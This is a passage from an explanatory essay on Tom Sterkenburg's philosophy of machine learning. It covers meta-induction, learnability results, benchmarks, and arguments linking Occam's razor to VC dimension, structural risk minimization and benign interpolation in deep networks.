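Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, has a more ambitious proposal, which tries to justify induction without assuming anything about the world. He first proves that meta-induction is optimal, meaning that it predicts about as well as the best method in a given pool, whatever happens. He then observes that scientific induction has done best so far, so meta-induction now supports using it.

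A meta-inductivist should predict with probabilities, averaging the methods' predictions and giving more weight to methods with better records. Copying whichever method has the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. Events could turn out so that the copied method is wrong every time, although one of the two must be right at least half the time. With log loss, the weighted average is the mixture from the previous section, and if *K* methods start with equal weight, its total loss is at most log₂ *K* bits more than the best method's.

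Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, found that the meta-inductive argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim", with two qualifications. First, science must have been far more successful than its rivals. If it has only a small lead, many rivals could together outweigh it, and the meta-inductivist's prediction could differ from the scientific one. Second, the argument justifies following science only for now. If horoscopes began to predict better than science, meta-induction would eventually switch to them, and science's good record so far can't rule that out. Sterkenburg thinks the argument may still be the closest anyone can get to a justification of induction.

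Sterkenburg also saw a problem with Schurz's theorem covering only a fixed, finite pool of methods, since people keep inventing new ones. In a follow-up paper, he argued that meta-induction would have to remain optimal as the pool grows.

Schurz has answered both the complaint about the pool and the one about "for now". He extended the theorem to growing pools, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. This condition makes sense because the average excess loss depends on the logarithm of the number of methods divided by the number of rounds. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), Schurz also develops a version of meta-induction that he says justifies general conclusions as well as predictions of the next outcome. In *Crossing Levels* (2023), Leah Henderson of the University of Groningen criticizes Schurz's second step, the transfer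 of the justification from meta-induction to ordinary induction.

Wolpert has also criticized the proposal, claiming that it favours a prior distribution friendly to induction. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies that meta-induction depends on any particular prior. The optimality proof supports him, since it covers every possible sequence of events. But meta-induction depends on its pool of methods much as ERM depends on its model class. If every method in the pool is poor, meta-induction will be poor too.

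### New hypotheses and computable learners

Bayesians have their own version of the growing pool. A standard Bayesian spreads prior probability over a fixed set of hypotheses, and if the true one is among them, the predictions will almost certainly converge on the correct probabilities. But scientists often think of the right hypothesis only after the data start to come in. Sylvia Wenmackers and Sterkenburg's former supervisor, Jan-Willem Romeijn, had proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that can add hypotheses along the way.

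In a 2022 paper, Sterkenburg and the statistician Rianne de Heide proved that this proposal loses the guarantee of convergence, even after someone has put forward the true hypothesis. This is because people can tailor new hypotheses to past data. If those hypotheses get credit for fitting that data, a stream of them can keep taking probability away from the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide instead evaluate each new hypothesis only on data that arrive after its introduction, which restores a version of the guarantee.

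Sterkenburg's paper for the 2022 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) concerned a different gap in the theory. In the usual framework, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a class of classifiers is learnable if some learner will, with high probability, do nearly as well as the best classifier in the class once it has enough data. Any mathematical function from samples to classifiers counts as a learner, even one that no computer could calculate. A class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension, a measure of capacity, is finite.

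Sushant Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a computer program can learn every such class if a computer can list its classifiers and the program may return classifiers from outside the class. Sterkenburg proved that the answer is no by constructing a class that meets these conditions but that no program can learn. A model class can therefore come with a mathematical guarantee that no usable algorithm achieves. He also showed that no general procedure can decide whether a given class is learnable.

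## What does his Munich group study, and what has it argued about deep learning?

Sterkenburg's arguments about Solomonoff and Wolpert rely heavily on inductive bias, but researchers have no agreed general definition of it. The first aim of his Emmy Noether project is to supply one, according to the DFG's *The epistemology of machine learning*. His starting idea is to describe a method's inductive bias by the conditions under which it learns successfully, and to use learning theory to state those conditions exactly for each method.

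The group plans to apply this definition to debates about why deep neural networks work so well and about algorithmic fairness. In the fairness debate, "bias" usually means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. The group asks how this kind of bias and inductive bias affect each other.

The project's last part is a pragmatist theory of knowledge for machine learning, in the tradition of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that writing down a question about a belief isn't enough to make someone really doubt it. In his 2025 paper on Occam's razor, Sterkenburg similarly holds that people always start from beliefs they don't doubt, and that the useful question is how to improve them. On this view, the regress of assumptions matters less, because someone who has settled on a model class needs only a good way to proceed from it.

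### The group and its work on benchmarks

MCML's *Research Group Tom Sterkenburg* lists one postdoc, Timo Freiesleben, and one doctoral student, Katia Parshina. MCML describes the group's research as extending the center's scope. In *Katia Parshina, M.Sc*, Parshina says she is working on the definition of inductive bias, drawing on philosophers' accounts of scientific inference and explanation. Sterkenburg is also a fellow of relAI, a school for research on reliable AI, but he appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, alignment or governance.

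Freiesleben studies benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark like an intelligence test, whose scores support wider conclusions only with extra assumptions. Their main example is ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, but models may have become better at ImageNet without becoming better at recognizing images in general.

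Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new photographs with the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study, 16 models kept nearly the same order on other image tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings, but not scores, carry over to other image tasks. The scores also depend on an odd rule that counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is the right label. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as fully correct.

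Freiesleben and Zezulka say that formal epistemologists, including Sterkenburg and Grünwald, have largely overlooked benchmarks, although machine learning researchers rely on them heavily. A benchmark can show that a network does well on new images, but not why it does. Sterkenburg has approached the question of why in three papers on Occam's razor.

### The core argument: guarantees need a simple model class

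ERM's guarantee holds only if the generalization gap, the difference between training error and true risk, is small for every classifier in the model class at once. Whether it is depends on the class's capacity, which is how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data.

The standard measure of capacity for yes/no classification is the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. A class of classifiers "shatters" a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter, or infinite if there is no largest set.

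The eight oatmeal rules that use at most one feature have a VC dimension of 3. They can shatter a set of three bowls, one that is only hot, one that is only bright and one that only reeks, because they produce all 2³ = 8 labellings of it. For example, "tasty if hot" picks out the first bowl, and "tasty if cold" picks out the other two. Four bowls have 16 labellings, which is more than eight rules can produce. The class of all 256 classifiers shatters all eight kinds of bowl, so its VC dimension is 8.

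Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the gap shrinks reliably for the whole class, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. With *n* cases and a probability δ of failure, the gap is at most a constant times

√((VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) ÷ *n*)

Sterkenburg builds his "core argument" on this theorem, without assuming that the truth is simple. People who want ERM's guarantees must choose a class of low capacity. Since they have reason to want the guarantees, they have reason to prefer simple classes.

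An obvious objection is that capacity isn't what people normally mean by simplicity. Scientists often count adjustable parameters instead, and a family of sine waves shows that a rule with few parameters can have a large capacity. Label a number *x* "yes" if sin(α*x*) is positive and "no" otherwise. The family has one parameter, α, but it can give any labels to the points 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. To find α, write 0 for each "yes" and 1 for each "no", add a final 1, read the result as a binary fraction, and multiply by 2π. For "yes, no, yes" the fraction is 0.0101, or 5/16. Each doubling of *x* moves the digits one place to the left, and the sine is positive when the first digit after the point is 0. This works for any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

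Sterkenburg replies that a class able to fit anything is complex in a natural sense. Capacity also has an advantage over parameter counts and program lengths, because it doesn't depend on the language used to describe the classifiers. But it applies only to whole classes. A small class of only complicated classifiers also has low capacity and gets the same guarantee, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a classifier just because it is simple.

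The argument also doesn't establish how simple a class of classifiers should be. A class with only one classifier has a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg says prior knowledge has to limit the push towards simplicity, since a very simple class may contain no good classifier. People often turn to machine learning because they know too little to choose a small class, and in those cases the argument gives little practical help.

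### Trading fit for simplicity

The second paper, a preliminary version from June 2026, is about regularization, which means giving up some fit to the training data in return for simplicity. Sterkenburg analyses Vapnik's method of structural risk minimization (SRM). The user divides a large model class into a sequence of smaller ones, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves. SRM adds a penalty to each classifier's training error and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The penalty is the bound on the generalization gap for the smallest class that contains the classifier, so it grows with that class's capacity.

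Suppose the best classifiers in three classes have these figures:

| Class | Training error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic curves | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Tenth-degree curves | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

ERM on the combined class would choose the tenth-degree curve, because it makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, while SRM chooses the quadratic. With high probability, each total is an upper limit on the classifier's true risk, so SRM picks the classifier with the lowest such limit.

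John Norton, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, would say that this only hides an assumption about the world. According to his material theory of induction, facts about the subject matter justify an inductive inference, and appeals to simplicity are indirect appeals to those facts. In curve fitting, for example, someone has to try families of curves in an order that matches which processes are stronger or more probable. If Norton is right, SRM's preference for simplicity is justified only where the truth is simple, and using SRM to defend Occam's razor would be circular.

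Sterkenburg answers that SRM can be a good strategy even for someone who has no view on whether the truth is simple. Imagine 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. To cover all of them at once, SRM has to add ln 100, about 4.6, to the VC dimension in the formula above. With δ = 0.05, this has the following effect on how far the chosen classifier's risk may exceed the best available:

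- If the best classifier is in class 25, SRM's margin is about 44% smaller than the margin for ERM on the largest class.
- If the best classifier appears only in class 100, SRM's margin is about 2% larger.

SRM has the better guarantee in 95 of the 100 cases and a only slightly worse one in the other five. This helps little if ERM's margin was already too wide to be useful, so Sterkenburg adds that users can usually tell whether they have been lucky. A classifier that comes from an early class and has a low training error is probably good. If its training error is high, or if SRM has to go far down the sequence, the user has reason to start again with different classes.

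I think this answers the charge of circularity, though Norton is still partly right. The guarantees are better when the user's sequence matches the domain, and they require the data to come independently from one stable distribution, which is also a fact about the domain. Sterkenburg proves that ERM can't provide a comparable learning guarantee for a class of infinite VC dimension, but he admits he hasn't proved that every method that can provide one must trade fit for simplicity.

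### Networks that fit random labels

Deep learning seems to break both rules. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a preliminary paper by Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Romeijn dated 5 August 2026, starts from a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. Herrmann is a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Romeijn is Sterkenburg's former supervisor.

Zhang's team replaced the training labels in a standard set of labelled images with random ones. Popular neural networks still learned to reproduce these labels almost perfectly, but they did badly on new images because the random labels were unrelated to the images. When trained on the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones.

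Because the networks could fit random labels, the part of the model class that their training procedure reaches must have high capacity. This ruled out the possibility that training reaches only a small part of the huge class and so keeps the effective capacity low. Zhang's team also switched off three common forms of regularization, and the networks did only slightly worse on new images. So the networks generalized well without a simple model class and without trading fit for simplicity.

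Researchers call this benign interpolation: good performance on new data by a model that fits its training data perfectly. A short calculation, which Sterkenburg and colleagues draw from work by Mikhail Belkin's team, shows why classical bounds can't explain it when the labels are noisy. Suppose that even the best possible classifier gets 10% of new cases wrong:

1. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of 0.
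2. Its true risk is at least 0.10, because no classifier can do better.
3. Its generalization gap is therefore at least 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

More data can't reduce this. The classical bounds for a class of finite capacity shrink towards zero as the sample grows, so they can't hold for a network that keeps fitting noisy data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues call any bound here "vacuous", which is a little too strong. A bound of 0.11 would still show that the network is almost as good as possible, though it would have to come from another kind of theory.

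All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. A guarantee that covers every distribution requires a class of low capacity, but a method can do well on particular data without such a class.

### Is simplicity the explanation?

If many classifiers fit the data perfectly, the training procedure must somehow select one. Several computer scientists think that it selects a simple one, and that this explains the success of deep learning.

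In Belkin's version, the procedure should select the smoothest function that fits the data, which he calls "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Zhang's team proved part of this for linear models with more parameters than data points, showing that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, picks the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Because a larger class of functions may contain a smoother perfect fit, Belkin's proposal could also explain "double descent", a pattern in which error on new data falls as models grow, then rises, and falls again once they are large enough to fit all the training data.

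Andrew Gordon Wilson and, separately, Chris Mingard and colleagues understand simplicity as low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate the pattern. On their account, a network can represent almost any pattern but favours the simple ones. That would allow it to fit random labels and still learn the real pattern when there is one.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may be biased toward simple functions, but they object to inferring from this that the networks generalize well. The classical theory has a theorem connecting the capacity of a model class to the generalization gap. They know of no comparable theorem for the smoothness or description length of a single model, and these measures also depend on the choice of coordinates or language. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar methodological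 principle.

The hardest case for them is a family of results called compression bounds, which do apply to individual models. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a code for describing models. In the simplest such bound, a model that takes *k* bits to describe has, with high probability, a generalization gap of at most

√((*k* ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2*n*)

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 5,000 bits has a gap of at most about 0.19. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the bound for a network that encodes them is above 1 and rightly uninformative. Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues have obtained informative bounds for real networks with a more refined version of this bound, and present them as a form of Occam's razor.

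Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code. Lotfi's team attributes this to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is again an assumption about the data.

This reply seems only partly successful. The bound holds whether or not the data are simple, and users can see from the compressed size whether they were lucky. Sterkenburg defends SRM in much the same way, and in the regularization paper he treats a description-length rule as a special case of SRM. So a theorem does connect short descriptions to generalization, relative to a code chosen in advance. But it doesn't explain why networks trained on real data should be compressible, and the objection still holds on that point.

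Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill the gap without endorsing any. One is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. The most modest is to look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, argue that natural images share specific statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Some evidence supports this last approach. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.
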